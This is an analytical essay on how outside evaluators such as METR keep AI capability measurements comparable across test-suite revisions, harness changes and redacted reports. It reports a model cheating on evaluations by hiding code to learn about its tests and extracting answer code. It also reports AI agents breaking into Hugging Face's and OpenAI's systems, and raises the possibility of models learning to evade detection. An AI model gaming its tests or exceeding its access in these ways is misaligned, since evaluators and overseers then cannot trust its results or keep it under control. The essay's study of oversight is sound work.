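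The added long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had measured how long humans took for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, so the part of the scale that matters most for new models relied mainly on researchers' estimates of those times.

METR had estimates for 33 models on the old suite and re-estimated 14 of them. It gave three reasons for leaving out the rest. Some models were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Some had been so far behind the best models at release that a new estimate was unlikely to affect the trend. METR did not say how many models it left out for each reason.

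METR's comparison gives both figures for seven models.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

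Claude Opus 4.5's estimate rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes between the two versions, a small change compared with the uncertainty in either figure. But estimates for the oldest models fell and those for the newer ones rose, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Annual growth is 2^(365/D), where D is the doubling time in days, so it rose from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Extrapolating one year from Claude Opus 4.5's estimate in each version gives about 22 hours on the old trend and about 37 hours on the new one.

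METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts a small change in what the number measures. That seems reasonable, but it means part of the apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks.

The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 was 196 days in both versions. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and combined their old figures with the new figures for later models. If testing those three models on the new suite lowered their estimates, as it did for GPT-4, the long-run trend would also be steeper.

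Old figures can stay in circulation after a revision. METR's page of current results still uses GPT-5's old estimate, about 2 hours 17 minutes, to explain time horizons, though the new estimate is over an hour longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has two different results even on the old suite. METR reported 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025, but the comparison published with the revision lists 173 minutes (2 hours 53 minutes), with no explanation of the difference. The 11-minute gap hardly matters here, but someone who found both numbers in ten years might wonder which checkpoint or method produced each one.

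### Separating the harness from the tasks

METR changed its harness at the same time as its tasks. It had built the old one, Vivaria, in 2023, and moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To find out how much of the shift came from the harness, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both. It also ran three of the five on the new tasks in both. The results for those three, in minutes, were:

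| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR concluded that the harness accounted for a relatively small share of the changes. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect made almost no difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It lowered o3's estimate by 17 percent on the old tasks but raised it by about 3 percent on the new ones, so no single correction for the harness works even for one model. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria on the old tasks, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts or other details suited them better.

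Without these runs, someone might have attributed the whole shift to the new tasks or to the new software. METR could do the runs because it had both harnesses, both sets of tasks and working access to the models. An evaluator taking over from METR would probably start with only Inspect, which anyone can download.

### When the tests become too easy

A suite saturates when models succeed at so many of its tasks that too few remain to tell which model is better. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 31 long tasks take a person 16 hours and that β is 1. A model with a 64-hour horizon should succeed at 80 percent of them, or about 25. One with a 128-hour horizon should succeed at 89 percent, or about 28. The second model is twice as capable by METR's measure but solves only about three more tasks. With one attempt at each task, luck could easily move the count by two.

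METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 hours to nearly 98, according to Aigazine. On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep curves had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. METR found that the correction cut recent models' estimates by up to 20 percent, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours.

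METR could apply this correction to retired models because the correction uses only their stored scores, while a change in the tasks requires new runs. This is a practical reason to keep scores for individual tasks, since nobody can recompute a headline number from that number alone.

Near the limit of a suite, even choices that look harmless affect the result. Opus 4.6 failed a few very easy tasks, and the logistic curve had to become flatter to fit those failures, so it crossed 50 percent at a longer task length. When METR recalculated as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Reasonable alternative curves lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 35 percent.

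In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol then created a further problem by cheating. In one case, METR found that the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without its usual restrictions, but the extra access could not settle how to treat the cheating.

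Scoring these runs differently changed the estimate more than twentyfold. When they were scored as failures, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the interval then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours (over five years of full-time work). METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a newer model may score differently because of an instruction that made no difference to its predecessor.

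### What replaced the full suite

METR changed its approach over the summer. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do, but did not find one. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit from testing alone. It thought the model was roughly on trend, partly because of a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic.

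By September, information from the developer had become the main evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee, and what it knew about earlier models. It also ran a few tests of its own over 10 business days. In one, called Sunlight, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report.

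METR (2026) also had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 that month, and tested it on five tasks instead of the 228 in its suite. The five included Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and a set of exercises in judging conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Anthropic judged Opus 5.5's research abilities to be equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1 and said external testing was consistent with its assessment.

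METR had used both of these tasks for Mythos 5.1, so it could compare the two models directly. The speedrun also saturates more slowly than a task with a pass mark, because a better model can keep improving its result. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based primarily on the speedrun and information from Anthropic. But one task can't show whether a gain extends to other kinds of work, and a model that happens to be good at this sort of optimization would look like a bigger advance than it is.

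METR published a larger update in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used evaluations of public models and warned that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

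Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a human work week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months (110 days). This is shorter than January's figure of 131 days for models since 2023, but longer than METR's January figure of 89 days for models since 2024. Whether progress has sped up or slowed down therefore depends on which earlier figure one uses, and the tasks have changed again since then.

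### Linking two suites

Linking uses items or test-takers common to two tests to put their scores on one scale. Schools use it to compare exam results from different years. An AI evaluator can run several models on both its old and new suites, calculate the average change in their scores, and apply that change to the old scores of models it can no longer run.

The numbers in this example are invented. Four models have been through both suites:

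| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | New ÷ old | d = ln(new ÷ old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| C | 80 | 84 | 1.05 | 0.049 |
| D | 160 | 224 | 1.40 | 0.336 |

The average of d is 0.176. Since e^0.176 is 1.19, the new suite gives horizons that are about 19 percent longer on average. The standard deviation of d is 0.130, and dividing it by the square root of the number of models gives the standard error:

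0.130 / √4 = 0.065

Suppose the developer has retired model E, which had a horizon of 60 minutes on the old suite. The linked estimate is 60 × 1.19, or about 72 minutes. With only four models, a 95 percent interval for the average shift extends about 3.2 standard errors either way, giving a range of 58 to 88 minutes for E. That range covers only uncertainty about the average, and E's horizon might shift by more or less than the average, as A's and D's did. Allowing for this widens the range to about 45 to 114 minutes, and the original 60-minute figure was also uncertain.

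The method assumes that the true shift is the same at every level of capability, but in METR's January revision it clearly varied. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by a third or more, while those for the other five models rose. Averaged in the same way, the seven changes come to a decrease of about 4 percent, which describes none of the models. If an evaluator had used that average to link GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it would have moved the old estimate of 173 minutes to about 166. Using only the five newer models, whose estimates rose by 23 percent on average, would have given about 212. METR did not have to choose between these figures, because the model was still available and METR added a new measurement in February.

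In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) suggests one reason why the shift varies. Fithian analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models using item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of successes and failures. In this analysis, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much easier step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

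GPT-4's estimates all lie in the flat part of this curve. A slight change in measured ability there can halve the horizon, so the drop from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may have reflected only a small difference in performance. The same change in ability would change Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by a much smaller percentage.

Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always means the same amount, as a degree does for temperature. If so, linking can still help to rank models, but it can't support claims about the size of an improvement, such as that one model improved twice as much as another. A ranking may often be enough for a release decision, provided that one of the ranked models has a safety record.

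Comparing models on tasks that both versions of a test share avoids part of the problem. METR kept 155 of its 170 old tasks and changed the definitions of 40 of them, which leaves 115 on which a retired model's old runs should still be valid. An evaluator can apply updated human times to old scores without running anything. It could also compare old and new models on those 115 tasks alone, but this would leave out most of the long tasks, on which new models differ most. The evaluator would also have to allow for the change of harness.

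Links between entirely different measures are weaker still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines time horizons that forecasters inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. At 80 percent success, these horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as evidence against the forecasts. Some of the gap must come from comparing tidy test tasks with messier real work, so the ratios don't show how much of the error comes from converting index scores into time horizons.

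### Drugs and weapons

Drug trials have a version of this problem. When an effective treatment exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so a sponsor may run a non-inferiority trial instead. This kind of trial aims to show that a new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose an old antibiotic once cured 15 more patients in every hundred than a placebo. If a new trial shows that the new drug cures at most 5 fewer than the old one, the sponsor can infer that it would cure at least 10 more than a placebo.

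The inference depends on the constancy assumption, which is that the old drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. If bacteria have become resistant and the old drug now cures only 4 more than a placebo, a new drug that cures 5 fewer than the old one is useless. The trial would not reveal this because it has no placebo group. Under ICH E10, an international guideline on choosing control groups, sponsors should therefore keep the patients, the other permitted treatments and the method of measuring results close to those of the earlier trials.

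METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used similar reasoning. METR had already concluded that small further developments of GPT-5 were unlikely to pose the risks in question, and it found that the new model was such a development. To support this finding, it also looked for changes to the model's design, its training incentives and what it could do in the world, any of which might have made the earlier conclusion irrelevant. Checking directly for such changes is more useful than comparing two scores.

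Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a gradual change, even if every comparison is sound. In medicine, a drug slightly worse than its predecessor may become the standard for the next trial. If this keeps happening, the latest drug may be hardly better than a placebo, a problem statisticians call "biocreep". Similarly, if an AI developer accepted any increase of up to 20 percent in some dangerous ability from one model to the next, that ability could grow about 2.5-fold over five generations (1.2⁵) without anyone having approved the total increase. Also comparing every new model with one fixed reference model would expose the drift, as long as someone can still run the reference model.

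Weapons testers can usually test an older version alongside its upgrade, because the older one is often still in use. When a service upgrades a missile or an aircraft, it may run follow-on operational tests to check that the changes work and haven't broken anything else, and the testers can try both versions on the same range in the same week. More often, they have trouble comparing results because the enemy has changed. An upgraded missile may score lower than the original did ten years earlier because it faces better defenses, much as a stronger AI model may score lower on a harder test suite. In both cases, the remedy is to test the old version again under the new conditions.

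### What contracting out adds

Most of the problems described so far would arise even if developers did all their own testing. Models would outgrow the tasks just as quickly, and in-house engineers would still replace old software, correct mistakes and argue about cheating. The January revision involved no change of evaluator. By April 2026, Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, for reasons unrelated to who held the contract.

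Contracting out makes it harder to compare an old model with a new one after the test has changed. A developer that does its own testing and has kept a retired model can run the new test on it. When an outside evaluator does the testing, the developer has the model and the evaluator has the private tasks, so neither can test the old model on the new suite without the other. If they have parted on bad terms, or the evaluator has closed, the comparison may be lost even though the model and the tasks still exist.

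Short contracts also favor quick tests. METR needs about ten business days for one full run of its suite, so a short contract leaves little time to retest an older model for comparison. A developer has less reason to pay for that retest than for results on the model it is about to release.

Outside evaluators help keep results comparable because they work with many companies. METR's series goes back to GPT-2, from 2019, and no single developer could have produced it from its own models. However, the continuity of the series depends heavily on one organization. A second evaluator with different tasks would provide a check on METR, but it would have to run some of the same models before anyone could combine the results.

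### Keeping comparisons possible

The simplest remedy is to publish the task code, so that anyone can repeat a test. About 15 percent of METR's suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, its set of AI research problems. When METR excluded the public tasks, most models did about equally well, but Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from nearly 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at the kind of optimization in RE-Bench, and that a handful of tasks had a large effect. Even when developers behave honestly, publishing a task makes high scores on it harder to trust.

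Evaluators can publish their analysis code and task-level scores with much less risk. METR publishes both, and outsiders such as Fithian and ErnestScribbler have used its data to test its assumptions. Publishing the code and scores lets others recompute old results with new methods, but it doesn't let them run an old model on a new task.

Comparing results across a change of test suite requires a period in which the old and new suites are both in use. METR's comparison of its two harnesses is a good example. The choice of models matters as much as the number. If METR had compared only four recent models, it would have seen the January revision raise scores but missed the drop for GPT-4. An evaluator should include weak, middling and strong models, and run them before their developers withdraw them. METR did this for an early version of GPT-4 and for OpenAI's o1-preview, which it tested on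 the new tasks in the old harness while it still could.

*Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* describes a smaller exercise of this kind. METR gave six models the original NanoGPT speedrun and up to $10,000 each for computing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by 1 to 1.5 percent. People had achieved improvements of about 1 percent at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. Because all the models attempted the same problem, their generations can be compared without linking results from different tests.

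Models whose weights anyone can download make useful permanent reference points, since no developer can withdraw them. METR has already tested several. These models are some months behind the best closed models, so a link based on them would provide little information about the top of the scale. Outside computing providers also run them in slightly different ways, and METR has to find one that is stable and keeps no copy of its private tasks. METR left GPT-2 out of the revision, although anyone can still download it, because it would have needed a different setup.

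Evaluators can rerun older closed models only if the developer cooperates. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This prevents permanent loss, but an evaluator also needs the developer to host the model again and grant access. A contract could require this for a few named models whenever the evaluator revises its suite. At about 1,000 runs per model, three reference models would add about 3,000 runs, a modest amount of work if the suite is revised only once a year.

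The contract should identify the exact checkpoints, because model names change. The version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that METR tested in September appears as "Model 3 Early" in METR's later assessment of AI research at Anthropic. METR states the connection in its published summary. Without that statement, a later reader could have taken the two names for different models and counted one result twice.

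## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

An outside evaluator's access limits what its staff can learn about a model or a company, and its publication terms separately limit how much of that anyone else can use later. In the fall of 2026, METR's staff saw a wide range of Anthropic's internal data on how it develops models. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative, because Anthropic cut it.

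If a developer refuses access, no outsider gains the knowledge. If it restricts publication, a few people at the evaluator have the knowledge, but only for as long as they stay and remember it, or are allowed to keep their confidential files.

### Three levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to work. They propose three levels of access, which they believe match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice. The Code does not explain what each standard means in practice.

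| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an evaluator can conclude | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | Basic assurance, and whether some weaknesses exist | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some of the model's internal workings and train it further | Substantial | A more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do | A large jump in capability |
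| AL3 | White-box: see and alter the internal workings in full | Comprehensive | The most accurate assessment of risk | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Black-box access can include useful extras, such as the model's reasoning, a version trained without refusals, or the option of switching off safety filters. An evaluator that sees the model do something dangerous has good evidence that it can. Not seeing it is much weaker evidence. Suppose the evaluator makes 1,000 attempts and never gets a dangerous answer. If the true rate is p, the chance of this happening is

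(1 − p)^1000

which is 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below three in a thousand, which would still allow up to 3,000 dangerous answers in a million similar requests. Someone who thinks of a better prompt may also get a much higher rate.

With grey-box access, an evaluator can often avoid waiting for a rare answer to appear. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. For an answer of n tokens, the probability P of the whole answer follows from the probabilities of its tokens:

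ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

If an answer has five tokens and each has a probability of 0.1, the model will give that answer on average once in 100,000 attempts. An evaluator making 1,000 attempts would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, but an evaluator who can read the probabilities can calculate the rate directly. This works best for short, fixed answers, because a model can word a dangerous plan in many ways and, if it reasons first, can reach the same answer through many different chains of reasoning.

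Grey-box access may also let evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data). If a model refuses to answer questions about dangerous chemistry, fine-tuning can help show whether it lacks the knowledge or is only declining to share it. With white-box access, evaluators can also read and change the model's internal numbers as it processes text. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used such methods to find dangerous capabilities that testers had missed when they looked only at inputs and outputs.

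The information that comes with the model affects what a result means. The least a developer might share about its own tests is a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. A developer can share more by describing its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. It shares the most when it hands over full reports and transcripts, which let an evaluator check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Transcripts are also the most useful of these materials for teaching new staff, because they include the mistakes.

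Evaluators also need time. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less in 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run only the tools they already have, and rarely have time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed. An evaluator with a well-kept harness and experienced staff should therefore lose less from a short window than a newcomer. But a longer window delays the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the evaluator ends up testing an outdated version.

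### What changed by June 2026

When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it could see the model's reasoning and had OpenAI's written answers to its questions. It received more for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, including a "railfree" version without the usual restrictions and a guide for outside assessors on setting up OpenAI's Codex harness. METR had got lower scores with Codex than with its own harness in 2025, and the guide meant outside testers no longer had to work out the setup themselves.

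METR also received updated answers to a questionnaire from its pilot *Frontier Risk Report*. For the pilot, OpenAI and three other developers each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Reusing the questionnaire makes it easier to spot changes, as long as METR keeps the old answers and is allowed to compare them with the new ones.

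OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved inside the company. METR found this partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehavior, which suggested it would also notice more serious problems. METR could not have drawn this conclusion from its own tests alone, because it concerns how well OpenAI monitors its models as well as how the model behaves.

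The same evidence may be harder to interpret next time. If evaluators see less misbehavior in a later model, the model may be better behaved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI had become much more open with information, but the model access METR describes was still black-box in Charnock and colleagues' terms. METR could read the model's reasoning and test it without restrictions, but it does not list fine-tuning or any view of the model's internal workings as things OpenAI provided.

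### Six days inside OpenAI

People investigating an incident need different access from people testing a model before release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

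OpenAI gave the three evaluators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. To read them all in six days, each evaluator would have had to read about 56 a day. OpenAI raised their usage limits so that they could analyze the material quickly, and they used an automated classifier to sort the agents' messages. They combined two categories because the classifier was especially unreliable at telling them apart. Noting this in the report should keep a later investigator from reading too much into the figures.

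The outside investigators focused mostly on July 7 to 13. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI was still investigating, so its staff's understanding kept changing while they answered questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two separate documents, a 37-page report from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis from the outside investigators. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims. Readers need both documents for the full story, but outsiders have scrutinized the evidence behind only the investigators' analysis.

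After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run all the models involved and try to reproduce what happened. They would also need complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. To investigate more thoroughly, they could remove parts of the training data and study how the model's behavior changes. METR also thinks narrower investigations would be useful for establishing the basic facts quickly.

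Later investigators would also benefit from being able to run the models. A transcript records only what an agent did once. If the developer has kept the model and the test environment, investigators with access to both can change one condition at a time to find out why the agent did it.

### What staff can tell an evaluator

Some knowledge about a model is available only from the people who built it. METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic for its November assessment. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI assistance. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for Anthropic's faster progress. An evaluator with only benchmark scores could see progress speed up without knowing that the staff disagreed about the cause.

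Interviews work only if employees feel free to speak. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company's investigation found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three dispute the finding and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

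Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company's rules forbid, and a company can apply its rules more strictly to people who cause it trouble. The public statements do not show what the three shared or whether OpenAI would have treated other employees the same way.

In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, this would hurt evaluators, among others. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow may answer an evaluator's question but leave out a warning the evaluator did not know to ask for, and the warning would then be missing from the draft before anyone could redact it.

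Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a liaison to coordinate an evaluation. This would give evaluators someone to ask and employees a safe way to check what they may share. But a liaison who handles every question can also filter what evaluators learn, and may not know which engineer noticed something odd. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator directly would help with both problems.

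### Who controls the published text

METR's agreements differ in what the developer may remove and in what METR may reveal about the removals.

| Work | Developer's rights | How the developer used them, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post | METR made no changes to its conclusions, takeaways or tone |
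| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except the general scope and terms | OpenAI redacted nothing else important, except where the report notes it |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

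When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the same legal right as in 2025 to block conclusions based on non-public information, but METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. METR found OpenAI's review reasonable because a developer that can check a report for trade secrets can safely share more with the people writing it.

For the two November reports, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. This right helps later evaluators, who can at least tell where they lack information. METR can sometimes show that a redaction was harmless without it. For example, Sato has said that none of the redactions in METR's report on GPT-5 affected its conclusions.

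Developers can also influence a report without removing facts. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI commented on the draft in addition to its redactions, and Wijk and colleagues changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They disclosed this, and such comments often improve a report, but someone with only the final version cannot tell which passages originally expressed more concern.

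Developers keep similar controls in the newer embedded arrangements. Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal tools in October but kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). When OpenAI announced its four embedded assessments in November, it likewise said it could redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

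### METR's November report on Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. The access covered information about several stages of training, the computing power Anthropic used in each area, scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR did not test the unreleased models, and had not asked to. It relied on Anthropic's records and on interviews instead.

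Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which had not yet reached any conclusion on the question, disclosed that Anthropic had dropped the check, so a later evaluator at least knows to ask about it again.

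Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

The public report contains some of the evidence for this and leaves out much of the rest.

| Subject | What METR saw | What the public can see |
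|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Scores for released and unreleased models | A trend that includes unreleased models, with estimates and ranges |
| Staff opinion | Interviews and informal polls | Summaries and an average from the polls |
| Intermediate measures of progress | The key figures | A note that METR saw them |
| Improvements in algorithms | Estimates of progress | A note that METR saw them |
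| Bottlenecks and forecasts | The details | General conclusions without the details |

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4.

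The benchmark evidence alone therefore cannot rule out that progress barely sped up, or that its pace nearly tripled. METR estimated that the pace roughly doubled, partly because of evidence it could not publish. The benchmark evidence would have been even weaker if Anthropic had not allowed METR to include unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that results from the public models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models' results make a lasting acceleration much more likely.

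Mowshowitz also suspects that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That is possible, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. If so, readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. METR thought they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The missing details would matter most to whoever repeats the assessment. Suppose an evaluator finds in late 2027 that Anthropic is improving its models at four times the old rate. The evaluator would want to know whether a bottleneck that METR saw in 2026 had disappeared, or whether METR had underestimated the rate. It couldn't tell from the public report. METR's staff might be able to explain, if they still work there and are allowed to discuss what they saw. A different evaluator would have to start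 again, and could learn about the earlier evidence only from Anthropic.

METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on continued access has a reason to soften its criticism, though METR stated this problem at the top of its report.

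### Anthropic's reasons

On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company continues to assess. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

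Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, had made a similar argument in November. The worry about helping other developers is partly about safety, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could make matters worse. But the same information is valuable to Anthropic's competitors, so outsiders who haven't seen a removed passage can't tell whether Anthropic removed it for the public's benefit or its own.

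The argument is also stronger against publication than against confidential disclosure. A rival can read a public report, but could read one shown privately to a committee only if it leaked. White's letter did not discuss a private reading or give a date after which Anthropic might release the material. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as a worthwhile tradeoff for the report, thinks the US Congress should subpoena the company for the full version.

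Anthropic's agreement with METR's conclusions is useful but limited evidence. The company has seen the data, and a finding that its research is speeding up is awkward for it in some respects because it raises questions about whether safety work can keep pace, though investors might welcome it. Anthropic's agreement also does not help a later evaluator find out how METR reached its conclusions.

### Two versions of the August risk report

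METR also compared the private and public versions of an Anthropic report. In the public version, a risk report from August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

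METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement of "less than two" was therefore accurate by the central estimate, and Anthropic had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2, and nobody could measure the speed of research that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

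The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read only the public version in August would probably have thought they were still some way below it.

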